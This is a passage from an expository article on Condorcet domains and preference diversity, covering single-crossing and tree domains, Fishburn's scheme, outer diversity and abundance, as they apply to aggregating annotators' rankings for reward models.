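For example, let the features be detail and brevity, and give the four responses the values a = (10, 0), b = (9, 5), c = (6, 7) and d = (0, 10). As t rises from 0 to 1, the pairs switch at these points:

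| Pair | a, b | a, c | a, d | b, c | b, d | c, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of t | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Annotators with t = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 rank the responses abcd, bcad and dcba. The majority ranking is bcad, the same as the middle annotator's.

The weighted sum of the two features that uses the median annotator's weights therefore always reproduces the majority ranking. But training can produce a reward that contradicts the majority, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* by constructing cases with two features and three voters.

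The weights don't all have to be non-negative. If everyone values accuracy but some annotators like length and others dislike it, we can set the weight on accuracy to 1 and order the annotators by their weight on length. The difference in score between two responses is again a straight line as a function of that weight, so the domain is still single-crossing. But if annotators can disagree about the sign of both weights, two features are enough for a cycle. With responses a = (2, 1), b = (1, 2) and c = (0, 0), annotators with weights (2, 1), (−3, 2) and (1, −3) hold the rankings abc, bca and cab.

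With three features, cycles can occur even if all weights are positive. Let a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The score of each response is then simply the annotator's weight on its one feature:

| Weights | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | abc |
| (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 | bca |
| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 | cab |

These are the three rankings of the smallest Condorcet cycle. Permuting the weights 3, 2 and 1 in every possible way gives all six rankings, so the domain violates every never condition. The same construction with n features allows all n! rankings of n responses.

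Whether the domain is single-crossing depends on how the annotators' weights vary, not just on the number of features. Suppose there are a thousand features, but every annotator's weights mix the same two sets of weights, u and v, in the proportions 1 − t and t. The difference in score between two responses is then (1 − t) times their difference under u plus t times their difference under v. This is a straight line in t, as before, so the domain is single-crossing. The example with three features allows a cycle because the annotators' trade-offs vary in two independent ways.

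The two-feature result also depends on annotators using weighted sums. If each annotator instead has an ideal amount of each feature and prefers the response closest to that ideal, majority preferences can cycle with only two features. Elkind and colleagues show this by placing three voters and three alternatives in a plane.

### Single-peaked on a tree: a winner without a ranking

Sometimes responses have a centre but do not form a line. Suppose d is a plain answer, and a, b and c are the same answer with a table, a joke and a list of sources, respectively. Some annotators like the plain answer best. Others like one of the additions best but prefer the plain answer to the other two. We can draw these responses as a star, with d at the centre and a, b and c at the ends of three arms.

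A star is one kind of tree, a network with exactly one route between any two points. Each point in this tree is a response, whereas in a group-separable tree the responses appear only at the ends. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree if, along every route away from the annotator's favourite, each response ranks below the one before it. On a star, this only requires the centre to come first or second. The other responses can come in any order, so there are 2(n − 1)! such rankings of n responses, or 12 for four responses.

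Demange proved in 1982 that an odd number of annotators with such rankings always have a Condorcet winner. Because a tree has no loops, moving repeatedly from a response to a neighbour that beats it in a majority vote must end at a response, x, that beats all its neighbours. Suppose y is a response further away, and z is the neighbour of x on the route to y. An annotator who prefers x to z must have a favourite on x's side of the link between them, and therefore also prefers x to y. Since more than half prefer x to z, more than half prefer x to y.

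The majority relation can still contain a cycle below the winner. The rankings dabc, dbca and dcab, which the first section used to show such a cycle, are single-peaked on the star with d at its centre. Demange showed that a line is the only tree that guarantees a transitive majority relation. On a star, an extra never condition can make the majority relation transitive. For example, the eight rankings of Arrow's kind are exactly the rankings single-peaked on a star with b at the centre in which c is never last among a, c and d. A ring of responses is worse than a tree, since Elkind and colleagues report that every possible pattern of majority preferences can then occur.

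A majority winner is enough for choosing one response from a fixed set, but the guarantee of a winner can fail when the set changes. If the plain answer d is missing from the sample, the same three annotators rank the others abc, bca and cab, and no response beats both of the others by majority. The responses a reward model scores may not include the centre of the star, so they may have no majority winner. This problem does not arise on a line, because removing any response leaves the others in a line.

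## How many rankings a Condorcet domain holds, and how much of the ranking space it covers

At most four of the six orders of three responses can appear in a Condorcet domain. With more responses there are more triples, each with its own never condition, and the share of all rankings that one domain can hold falls quickly:

| Responses | All rankings | Largest Condorcet domain | Share | Single-peaked domain |
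|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 17% | 16 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 6.3% | 32 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 2.0% | 64 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 0.6% | 128 |

*Condorcet domains on at most seven alternatives* (Akello-Egwel, Leedham-Green and colleagues, 2025) uses exhaustive computer search to list every maximal domain on up to seven responses. Ignoring differences in labelling, there are 31 on four responses, 256,895 on six and 171,870,480 on seven. *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives* (Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis, 2023) also uses exhaustive search, to find the maximum size of a domain on eight. Nobody has determined the maximum for nine or more.

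### Fishburn's alternating scheme

In 1978 Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain has more than 2^(n−1) rankings, the size of the single-peaked and group-separable domains. Abello and Johnson disproved this in 1984, but Craven, unaware of their work, made the same conjecture in 1992 (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026, *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*). Craven's conjecture led Peter Fishburn to look for counterexamples, and he found a simple construction called the *alternating scheme*.

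Number the responses along a line. In each triple, the rule applies to the response that lies between the other two on this line. If its number is even, it is never first among the three, and if its number is odd, it is never last. A single-peaked domain, by comparison, uses "never last" throughout. For four responses a, b, c and d, the scheme says that b is never first among a, b and c or among a, b and d, and that c is never last among a, c and d or among b, c and d. Nine rankings obey all four rules:

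abcd, acbd, acdb, cabd, cadb, cdab, cdba, dcab, dcba

This is one more than the single-peaked domain has, but no annotator can put b first overall or c last overall.

Galambos and Reiner proved a formula for the size of Fishburn's domain. For an even number of responses n, starting at four, it is

$$2^{n-3}(n+3) - \binom{n-2}{n/2-1}\left(n-\tfrac{3}{2}\right)$$

which gives 14 − 5 = 9 for four responses. A similar formula holds for odd n. The size grows roughly like n·2^n, so its lead over the single-peaked domain widens as n increases.

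Akello-Egwel and colleagues' enumeration proves that for four to seven responses, every largest Condorcet domain comes from Fishburn's scheme. The scheme loses its lead at eight, with 222 rankings against 224. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *A heuristic search algorithm for discovering large Condorcet domains*, then beat it for ten and eleven responses, and Karpov and colleagues now have the largest known domains for every number from nine to 25:

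| Responses | Fishburn's domain | Largest known domain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 222 | 224 |
| 9 | 488 | 492 |
| 10 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 12 | 5,034 | 5,520 |
| 16 | 105,884 | 131,536 |
| 20 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |

The method uses a pattern seen in smaller cases, where deleting a suitable response from a largest domain leaves another domain that is as large as possible, or nearly so. To build a domain on n + 1 responses, the program takes two copies of a large domain on n responses, one without response x and the other without response y. If the copies have the same rule for every triple they share, together they determine the rules for all triples except the n − 1 that contain both x and y, and the program tries different rules for those. The later steps took days on several thousand processor cores. The search is not exhaustive, so the figures from nine responses upwards are lower bounds on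 the maximum.

### How fast the maximum grows

Fishburn also found a way to combine two domains, the *replacement scheme*. Take a Condorcet domain with four rankings of a, b and c. In each ranking, replace c by the pair d and e, in either order. The result is a domain with eight rankings of a, b, d and e. It is still a Condorcet domain, because neither a nor b ever comes between d and e, and any triple with only one of d and e inherits the rule that held for c. If f(n) is the size of the largest Condorcet domain on n responses, the scheme shows that

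$$f(n+m-1) \ge f(n)\,f(m)$$

Replacing one response with a domain on 20 responses adds 19 responses and multiplies the number of rankings by 3,155,366, an average factor of 2.198139 (the 19th root) for each added response. Karpov and colleagues conclude that the maximum domain size grows at least this fast in the long run. The previous best lower bound, 2.1973, came from *Coherent domains and improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, by the same four authors.

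Raz (2000), in *VC-dimension of sets of permutations*, proved that for some constant C, every Condorcet domain on n responses has fewer than C^n rankings. The proof assumes only that no three responses appear in all six orders. This is weaker than a never condition, which excludes two of the six, so the theorem does not give the best possible C. Cibulka and Kynčl (2011), in *Tight bounds on the maximum size of a set of permutations*, showed that no such bound holds if we require only that no four responses appear in all 24 orders, because the largest set then outgrows C^n for every C as n grows.

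The growth rate of the largest Condorcet domains is an open question. For n = 3 to 8 responses, the largest domain holds exactly 4 × 5^((n−3)/2) rankings, rounded up, which suggests growth by a factor of √5, or about 2.236, with each added response. For nine responses, the formula gives 500 rankings, eight more than the largest known domain holds.

Whatever the growth rate of the largest Condorcet domains, their share of all rankings tends to zero as responses are added, because the nth response multiplies the number of possible rankings by n. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses at once, and the largest known domain on nine responses contains 0.14% of the possible rankings. For 20 responses, the largest known domain contains about one ranking in 770 billion.

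### Why the number of rankings can mislead

Even if a domain covers only a tiny share of all rankings, annotators may not have to give up much, because an excluded ranking may differ from an allowed one only in the order of two neighbouring responses. A large domain may also contain many rankings that express nearly the same opinion. The list of 224 rankings for eight responses begins 12345678, 12345687, 12345867, 12345876, and these differ only in the order of the last three responses. Only four of the eight responses ever come first in this domain, and only four others come last. In the largest known domains on 20 responses, at most six responses ever come first.

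A small domain can be more varied in this respect. The rankings abcd, bdac, cadb and dcba form a maximal Condorcet domain, so adding any fifth ranking would allow a cycle. Each response comes first once, second once, third once and last once. Fishburn's domain has more than twice as many rankings but never puts b first. Akello-Egwel and colleagues report that maximal domains with only four rankings also exist for every number of responses above four, so a maximal domain isn't necessarily large.

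### Outer diversity

Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, propose measuring how far an arbitrary ranking is from the domain. The *swap distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of responses that they order differently. It is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. The distance from a ranking to a domain is its distance to the nearest ranking in the domain. *Outer diversity* is then

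$$1 - 2 \times \frac{\text{average distance from a random ranking to the domain}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where all n! rankings are equally likely and n(n−1)/2 is the number of pairs. On average, a random ranking disagrees with any fixed ranking on half the pairs, so a domain with only one ranking scores 0. The set of all rankings scores 1.

Suppose b is never last among three responses a, b and c. The domain is {abc, bac, bca, cba}, and the missing rankings are acb and cab. Each missing ranking is one swap from a ranking in the domain (acb from abc, cab from cba), so the average distance to the domain over all six rankings is 2/6, or 1/3. Dividing by the three pairs gives 1/9, so outer diversity is 1 − 2 × 1/9 = 7/9, or about 0.78. The other eight never conditions give the same value.

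For four responses, the same calculation already separates coverage from size:

| Domain on four responses | Rankings | Average distance | Outer diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcd, bdac, cadb, dcba | 4 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| Single-peaked | 8 | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| Balanced group-separable | 8 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Fishburn | 9 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Caterpillar group-separable | 8 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The average distance is how many of the six pairwise preferences an annotator with a random ranking would have to reverse, on average, to fit the domain. The single-peaked domain has eight rankings, but its average distance is barely smaller than that of the domain with four. The caterpillar domain, whose tree separates one response at a time from the rest, has one ranking fewer than Fishburn's but a smaller average distance.

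Annotators do not choose rankings at random. If one response is nonsense, hardly anyone will put it first, so a domain loses little by leaving out the rankings that do. Outer diversity gives these rankings the same weight as any other, so a domain may restrict a particular group of annotators less than its outer diversity suggests.

### Coverage depends more on the type of rule than on size

*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, a later paper by Faliszewski and colleagues, calculates outer diversity for all 256,895 maximal domains on six responses. The mean is 0.495, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Fishburn's domain, the largest, scores 0.538. The caterpillar domain has the highest score, 0.649, although it contains 32 rankings to Fishburn's 45. Six responses form 15 pairs, and an annotator with a random ranking would have to reverse an average of 2.6 of them to fit the caterpillar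 domain, 3.5 to fit Fishburn's and 3.8 to fit a typical maximal domain.

Across these domains, outer diversity has a correlation of 0.345 with size and 0.714 with the number of triples that satisfy a never-middle condition. Never-middle conditions may increase outer diversity because they allow rankings to be scattered across the whole space. By contrast, *peak-pit* domains satisfy a never-first or never-last condition on every triple. For up to seven responses, these are exactly the connected maximal domains, so their rankings occupy a single region.

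The largest domains are at a disadvantage in coverage because Fishburn's domains and all the record domains that Karpov and colleagues found are peak-pit domains. A search for the largest domain therefore tends to find different domains than a search for the best coverage.

The difference is clear with eight responses, where *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* gives these figures:

| Domain on eight responses | Rankings | Further rankings one swap away | Outer diversity |
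|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar group-separable | 128 | 704 | 0.613 |
| Balanced group-separable | 128 | 384 | 0.486 |
| Largest Condorcet domain | 224 | 544 | 0.435 |
| Single-peaked | 128 | 384 | 0.432 |
| Single-crossing (average of a sample) | 29 | 130 | 0.368 |

The largest domain has 96 more rankings than the single-peaked one but scores almost the same. Its own rankings and those one swap away total 768, compared with 832 for the caterpillar domain.

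### What happens with many responses

With more responses, domains of equal size can drift far apart in coverage, as the caterpillar and balanced domains do:

| Domain | Rankings | Limit of outer diversity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-crossing | at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 | 0 | theorem |
| Balanced group-separable | 2^(n−1) | 0 | theorem |
| Single-peaked | 2^(n−1) | 0 | conjecture, from simulations with up to 100 responses |
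| Caterpillar group-separable | 2^(n−1) | 1/2 | theorem, with an exact formula |
| Single-peaked on a star | 2(n−1)! | 1 | theorem, but the domain guarantees only a winner |

For the caterpillar domain on n responses, *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* proves that outer diversity is exactly

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{n-1} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\left(H_n - \tfrac{1}{2}H_{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}\right)$$

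where H_k is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For n = 3 this gives 7/9, as in the example above.

The limit is 1/2 because fitting a random ranking to a caterpillar tree changes the order of about a quarter of all pairs, and 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The tree's first branch requires one particular response to be above or below all the others. In a random ranking, this response is equally likely to be in any position, so moving it to the nearer end takes it past about a quarter of the others on average. The same happens at each later branch among the remaining responses.

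The first branch of a balanced tree instead separates two halves of the responses. In a random ranking, about half of the pairs with one response from each half are in the wrong order, whichever half goes on top. Choosing the better of the two orders barely reduces that number, so the domain covers the space hardly better than a single ranking does. Single-crossing domains cover the space poorly because they contain too few rankings. The paper proves that outer diversity tends to zero whenever the number of rankings grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

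Faliszewski and colleagues suspect that the caterpillar domain has the highest outer diversity of any Condorcet domain, for any number of responses. Their enumeration proves this for six responses. They also calculated that it has the highest outer diversity among group-separable domains with up to 100 responses, but there is no general proof. If they are right, no Condorcet domain can have an outer diversity much above 1/2 when there are many responses. Guaranteeing a majority ranking would then require an annotator with a random ranking to reverse about a quarter of their pairwise preferences.

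A guaranteed winner requires much less. In the star domain, the centre comes first or second, so any other ranking can be made to fit by moving the centre up to second place and keeping the other responses in order. With n responses, outer diversity is therefore 1 − 2/n + 4/n², which approaches 1 as n grows. With 100 responses, the star domain contains only 2% of all rankings but has an outer diversity of 0.98.

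### Other measures of diversity

Whereas outer diversity concerns the rankings outside a domain, *inner diversity* measures how hard it is to sort the rankings inside it into a few groups of similar opinions. In *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) calculate the smallest number of swaps of adjacent items that leaves at most k different rankings. The domain {abcd, dcba} needs six swaps for k = 1 but none for k = 2, because the annotators are polarised into two uniform groups. A diverse domain needs many swaps, relative to its number of rankings, for many values of k.

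For eight responses, inner and outer diversity both rank the caterpillar domain first, followed by the balanced, single-peaked and single-crossing domains. They order the caterpillar domain differently against a domain outside the Condorcet family, in which responses are random points in a cube and annotators prefer whichever response is closer to their own point. This domain, with about 2,300 rankings, scores higher than the caterpillar domain on outer diversity (0.72 against 0.61) but lower on inner diversity. Inner diversity is also harder to use, because it gives a list of scores instead of one number and because finding the best division into groups is NP-complete for single-peaked and group-separable rankings, even with only two groups.

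A third approach counts features. Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, list attributes that a ranking can have, such as "a comes first" or "a is above b", and give each a weight. The diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that occur in at least one of its rankings. They describe eight versions, which differ in the attributes they count. Applying four of these to two domains from above gives conflicting verdicts:

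| What counts | abcd, bdac, cadb, dcba | Fishburn's nine rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that come first | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pairwise preferences | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Responses in each position | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Different rankings | 4 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Counting pairwise preferences is the crudest of these versions. Two opposite rankings contain both orders of every pair of responses, so they reach the maximum for any number of responses. With eight responses, two such rankings have an outer diversity of only 0.23.

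Maximizing the position count can conflict with avoiding cycles. For three responses, the smallest sets that put every response in every position are the two sets of rankings that produce a Condorcet cycle, such as {abc, bca, cab}. A never condition keeps one response out of one position, so no Condorcet domain on three responses can reach the maximum. With four responses, the conflict disappears, as the domain of four rankings in the table shows.

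Combining different measures of diversity requires choosing how to weight them. Ammann and Puppe compare {abc, cba} with {abc, bca}. The first set contains all six pairwise preferences but only five of the nine combinations of response and position, because b is second in both rankings. The second contains six of those combinations but only five pairwise preferences, because b is above c in both rankings. Which set is more diverse depends on whether pairs or positions get more weight.

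Their approach also does not account for how many people hold each ranking, which they call a major limitation. A thousand annotators split evenly between abc and cba count as no more diverse than 999 who hold abc and one who holds cba. Outer diversity is also the same for both groups, because it depends only on which rankings the domain contains.

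## Ampleness, copiousness and abundance: diversity on every small set of responses

Size and outer diversity describe a domain as a whole, but annotators usually compare only a few responses at a time. A domain that looks varied overall may allow very little disagreement about a particular three or four responses. In *Local Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2024) therefore count the orders that a domain allows on each small set of responses, and judge the domain by the set with the fewest.

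### Definitions

A domain is *(k, s)-abundant* if, for every set of k responses, at least s different orders remain when all other responses are deleted from its rankings. A domain is *ample*, or (2, 2)-abundant, if every pair of responses appears in both orders. A Condorcet domain is *copious*, or (3, 4)-abundant, if every triple appears in four orders, the most that a never condition permits.

A domain is ample if, for every two responses, some permitted ranking puts the first above the second and another puts the second above the first. It is copious if, for every three responses, the permitted rankings order them in four of the six possible ways.

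The domain {abcd, dcba} is ample but not copious, because each triple appears in only two orders. Any domain that contains two exactly opposite rankings is ample. A domain is also ample if every response comes first in some ranking, because for any two responses a and b, a ranking with a on top puts a over b and a ranking with b on top puts b over a.

Every copious domain is ample. If a domain is not ample, there are two responses, a and b, with a above b in every ranking. For any third response c, the only possible orders are abc, acb and cab, which are too few for the domain to be copious.

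A copious domain is maximal if it contains every ranking that satisfies its never conditions. It has four orders on every triple, and four orders are compatible with only one never condition. Any larger Condorcet domain would therefore have to satisfy the same conditions, so its extra rankings would already be in the original. A domain can also be maximal without being copious. Puppe and Slinko give the example {abcde, caebd, dbeac, edcba}, whose rankings put a, b and d only in the orders abd and dba.

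### Pairs on which everyone agrees

One pair of responses that every annotator ranks in the same order is enough to stop a domain from being ample. If response e is a copy of response a with a wrong date added, nobody will prefer e to a, so the annotators' rankings cannot form an ample or a copious domain, however much they disagree about the other responses. With nine responses, though, only seven of the 84 triples contain both a and e, and leaving out either response removes the problem. Karpov and colleagues found a similar case in students' rankings of university courses, caused by one compulsory course.

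This failure is harmless because the annotators really do agree. In other cases the agreement is a price of avoiding cycles. The smallest maximal domain that is not ample has 12 rankings of five responses:

abcde, abced, abecd, acbde, acbed, acebd, adbce, adcbe, dabce, dacbe, dbace, dcabe

Every ranking puts a above e, and the never conditions on other triples force this. These seven triples each appear in four orders, so each has exactly one rule:

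| Triple | Rule |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | a never last |
| a, b, d | b never first |
| a, c, d | c never first |
| b, c, d | d never middle |
| b, c, e | e never first |
| b, d, e | b never last |
| c, d, e | c never last |

Suppose someone puts e above a. By the first rule, a is above b or above c. The rules are symmetric in b and c, so assume a is above b. Then e is also above b, and since b is not last among b, d and e, b must be above d. Since d is below b and never in the middle of b, c and d, it is also below c. Because e is not first among b, c and e, c is above e. The ranking is therefore ceabd, which breaks the third rule by putting c first among a, c and d. An annotator who sincerely prefers e to a has no permitted ranking, even though none of the seven rules involves both a and e.

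Akello-Egwel and colleagues found only three domains of this kind among the 1,362 maximal domains on five responses, but they become more common with more responses. Even large domains can be of this kind. On seven responses, where no Condorcet domain has more than 100 rankings, some maximal domains with 93 rankings still contain a pair on which everyone must agree.

### The least diverse set or the total?

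Judging a domain by its least diverse set of responses is egalitarian, and Karpov and colleagues compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off. The equality is between sets of responses, not annotators. The alternative is to add up the number of orders on each set, so that many orders on one set can make up for few on another.

Hashemi and Endriss, in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, propose indices that add up. Each assigns a number to a profile, with zero for a profile in which all annotators hold the same ranking. One family counts the different orders of k responses that occur in the profile, over all sets of k, and subtracts the number of sets. Two small Condorcet domains show how the choice matters for triples:

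| Triple | Orders in {abcd, bcda, adcb, dcba} | Orders in {abcd, badc, dcba} |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 3 |
| a, b, d | 4 | 3 |
| a, c, d | 4 | 3 |
| b, c, d | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |
| Fewest | 2 | 3 |

After four is subtracted, Hashemi and Endriss's index is 10 for the first domain and 8 for the second, so the first is more diverse by this measure. The second is more diverse by abundance. In the first domain, a could be a refusal that annotators rank either top or bottom, while b, c and d are answers of increasing length. The domain allows annotators to prefer short answers or long ones, but not to rank the middle length above both others. If a developer collects comparisons of b, c and d only, the first domain allows less disagreement than the second, despite its higher index.

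When k equals the total number of responses, Hashemi and Endriss's index is the number of different rankings minus one. They prove that comparing profiles by this number is the only method that meets three conditions. The comparison must depend only on which rankings occur, it must not change when the same new ranking is added to both profiles, and a profile with any disagreement must count as more diverse than one with none. Abundance on pairs or triples violates the last condition. Two annotators with the rankings abcd and abdc disagree, but they agree on the pair a, b and the triple a, b, c, so the lowest count is one, the same as if their rankings were identical. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to prefer totals to the lowest count.

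The other two families use swap distance. One sums the distances between all pairs of annotators, and the other sums each annotator's distance to a compromise such as the majority relation. In their paper on k-Kemeny scores, Faliszewski and colleagues repeat an earlier objection that such indices measure disagreement and confuse diversity with polarisation. The objection applies to the sum of distances between annotators, which is largest when half the annotators hold one ranking and half hold its exact opposite, because they then split evenly on every pair of responses. On triples, such a group has an abundance of only two orders.

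Abundance requires someone to choose what to count, a weakness that Faliszewski and colleagues point out in all measures that count patterns in rankings. Karpov and colleagues address this by listing the lowest count across sets of k responses, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and comparing two domains at the first k where they differ. This gives pairs priority over triples, and triples priority over sets of four.

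### How few opinions are enough

A domain needs surprisingly few rankings to be copious. Karpov and colleagues give four rankings of eight responses in which every triple appears in four orders. With letters for their numbers, these are the rankings in the first column:

| Ranking | Order of the two halves | Order of pairs within a half | Order within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcdefgh | kept | kept | kept |
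| dcbahgfe | kept | reversed | reversed |
| fehgbadc | reversed | kept | reversed |
| ghefcdab | reversed | reversed | kept |

All four rankings come from the balanced group-separable tree, so their majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The tree has three levels, and each ranking either keeps or reverses each whole level. Any three responses separate at two of these levels. One response splits from the other two at the first, and those two split from each other at the second. For any two levels, the table has all four combinations of kept and reversed, and each combination puts the three responses in a different order. For example, a, b and e appear in the orders abe, bae, eba and eab.

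Such sets are rare. Up to relabelling, only seven Condorcet domains with four rankings achieve this on eight responses, and none do on nine. If we instead draw rankings at random from all 40,320 possible rankings of eight responses, we need 14 before the expected lowest number of distinct orders on any triple reaches four.

Six rankings, however, are enough to make a domain on 1,024 responses copious. The responses form a balanced tree, and the first ranking reverses nothing. At each level, a different set of three of the other five rankings reverses the order. There are ten such sets, so the tree can have ten levels and 2^10 = 1,024 responses. Any two sets share at least one ranking, and each contains a ranking that the other lacks. Together with the first ranking, this again gives all four combinations for any two levels.

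Johnson and Wickes (2021), in *Shattering k-sets with Permutations*, prove that for a large number n of responses, the smallest number of rankings that puts every triple in at least four orders lies between log log n and 2 log log n, with logarithms to base 2. Their result covers all sets of rankings, including those that allow cycles. According to Girão, Michel and Tamitegama (2024), in *Small families of partially shattering permutations*, the number of rankings needed to put every four responses in at least t orders grows like the square root of log n when t is five to eight, and like log n when t is nine or more.

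A copious group of annotators may therefore consist of four people, or of four camps whose members share the same ranking. Copiousness rules out agreement on any triple but guarantees little about larger sets. Four rankings give at most four orders on any set, whereas the whole balanced domain has eight on every set of four responses.

### Domains with more than 2^(k−1) orders

Single-peaked rankings stay single-peaked on the remaining line when we delete responses. A maximal single-peaked domain therefore has exactly 2^(k−1) orders on every set of k responses: two on pairs, four on triples, eight on sets of four and 16 on sets of five. Group-separable domains have the same counts, because deleting responses from a tree leaves a smaller tree. Some single-crossing domains are copious, but no single-crossing domain has more than seven orders on four responses or 11 on five.

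We can also combine two domains at the single-peaked level into a new one at that level. Take two such domains on separate sets of responses, and let each annotator choose a ranking from each domain and put either set entirely above the other. Suppose i of the k chosen responses come from the first set and j from the second. If the first domain has at least 2^(i−1) orders on those i responses and the second has at least 2^(j−1) on the other j, the combined domain has at least 2 × 2^(i−1) × 2^(j−1) = 2^(k−1) orders on all k.

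When there are few responses in total, some Condorcet domains do better. Fishburn's alternating scheme, for example, has 20 orders on five responses, where single-peaked rankings have 16. Karpov and colleagues checked every maximal domain and found that for up to six responses, no domain beats Fishburn's on sets of any size. With more responses, its advantage on small sets shrinks:

| Responses in total | Domain | Rankings | Fewest orders on four | On five | On six |
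|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fishburn | 20 | 8 | 20 | – |
| 6 | Fishburn | 45 | 8 | 19 | 45 |
| 7 | Fishburn (largest) | 100 | 8 | 16 | 42 |
| 8 | Fishburn | 222 | 8 | 16 | 39 |
| 8 | Largest | 224 | 8 | 18 | 40 |
| any | Single-peaked | 2^(n−1) | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The fall to 16 on seven responses occurs because the middle response of any triple from 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 is 2, 4 or 6, so Fishburn's rule for even numbers, "never first", applies to all ten triples. Fishburn's domain is therefore single-dipped on these five responses and has 16 orders.

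A smaller domain can guarantee more orders on small sets of responses than the largest domain does. Deleting one response from the largest domain on eight responses leaves a domain of 96 rankings on seven, with at least 18 orders on every five. The largest domain on seven responses has 100 rankings but guarantees only 16 orders on every five. On eight responses, two maximal domains with 219 rankings have at least 41 orders on every six, while the largest domain, with 224 rankings, guarantees only 40.

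Abundance on larger sets does not always carry over to smaller ones. Fishburn's nine rankings of four responses include only one, abcd, that orders a, b and c as abc. If we remove it, eight rankings remain, as many as in the single-peaked domain, but a, b and c appear in only three orders. Karpov and colleagues worked out how much a Condorcet domain must keep:

| Orders on every larger set | Guaranteed on every four | Guaranteed on every triple |
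|---|---|---|
| 8 on four | – | 3 |
| 9 on four | – | 4 |
| 16 on five | 6 | 2 |
| 18 on five | 7 | 3 |
| 19 on five | 8 | 4 |
| 43 on six | 7 | 4 |

Copiousness implies ampleness, but this is the only case in which having the single-peaked count on sets of one size guarantees it on sets one element smaller. A developer who wants to know about disagreement on triples should therefore count the orders on triples directly.

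Domains very near the maximum size have less room for such gaps. In their later paper on record domains, Karpov and colleagues report that every maximal domain on seven responses with at least 94 rankings has at least as many orders on each set of four or five responses as a single-peaked domain does, while some with 93 rankings fall short for both set sizes. They also show that no peak-pit domain on nine responses with at least 16 orders on every set of five has more than 492 rankings, the size of the current record.

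### Why the advantage disappears

For any fixed k, if the total number of responses is large enough, every Condorcet domain has at most 2^(k−1) orders on some set of k responses. Karpov and colleagues derive this from Ramsey's theorem of 1930. Suppose we give every triple of n items one label from a fixed list. If n is large enough, some k of the items must have the same label on all their triples.

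We label each triple of responses with one never condition that it satisfies. We can number the responses so that the domain contains the ranking 12…n. This ranking puts the lowest number of each triple first, the middle one second and the highest last, which rules out three of the nine never conditions. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (Zhou and Markström, 2025) lists the remaining six. For large n, Ramsey's theorem then gives k responses whose triples all have the same label.

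It remains to count the orders of these k responses. Karpov and colleagues take the count from Raynaud, and we can check it one label at a time:

| Label on every triple | Consequence for the k responses |
|---|---|
| Lowest number never middle | The lowest number comes first or last. |
| Highest number never middle | The highest number comes first or last. |
| Middle number never last | The lowest or the highest number comes last. |
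| Lowest number never last | One of the two highest numbers comes last. |
| Middle number never first | The lowest or the highest number comes first. |
| Highest number never first | One of the two lowest numbers comes first. |

Each label leaves two options for placing one response. After that response is removed, the same label applies to the rest and again leaves two options, until one response is left. These k − 1 choices between two options give at most 2^(k−1) orders of these k responses, so the domain cannot guarantee more than that on every set of k.

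Ramsey's theorem gives a poor idea of how many responses are "enough". The numbers it involves grow extremely fast with k, and the only one known exactly, for two labels and k = 4, is 13. Computer searches show that the advantage disappears much earlier:

| Orders on every set | Limit for large n | Total responses for which this is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 on four | 8 | 4 |
| 17 or 18 on five | 16 | 5 to 8 |
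| 19 on five | 16 | 5 and 6 |
| 41 on six | 32 | 6 to 8, perhaps more |
| 42 on six | 32 | 6 and 7, perhaps more |
| 43 on six | 32 | 6 |

The "perhaps more" is needed because the search built larger domains by adding a response to a maximal domain. It could therefore miss any *discordant* domain, a maximal domain that stops being maximal whichever response we delete. There are five discordant domains on six responses, and those on seven have up to 60 rankings. Karpov and colleagues suspect that a discordant domain never exceeds 80% of the maximum size. If so, the "perhaps more" is unnecessary.

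These limits apply to sets of the size that annotators rank. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine responses at once. In any Condorcet domain on nine responses, some four of the responses appear in at most eight of their 24 possible orders, and some five appear in at most 16 of their 120.

Part of the ceiling applies even to rankings that allow cycles. Girão and colleagues prove that any m rankings have at most 2^(k−1) orders on some k responses if there are at least 2^(k(m+1)) responses in total. With that many responses, one can find two large groups such that each ranking puts one group entirely above the other. One then keeps a response from the second group, looks for two such groups inside the first, and repeats. In each ranking, every response kept is above all those kept later or below all of them, which leaves two options at each step. But three rankings and k = 4 already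 require 65,536 responses, so the limit that matters for annotation is the one for Condorcet domains.

### What equal counts can hide

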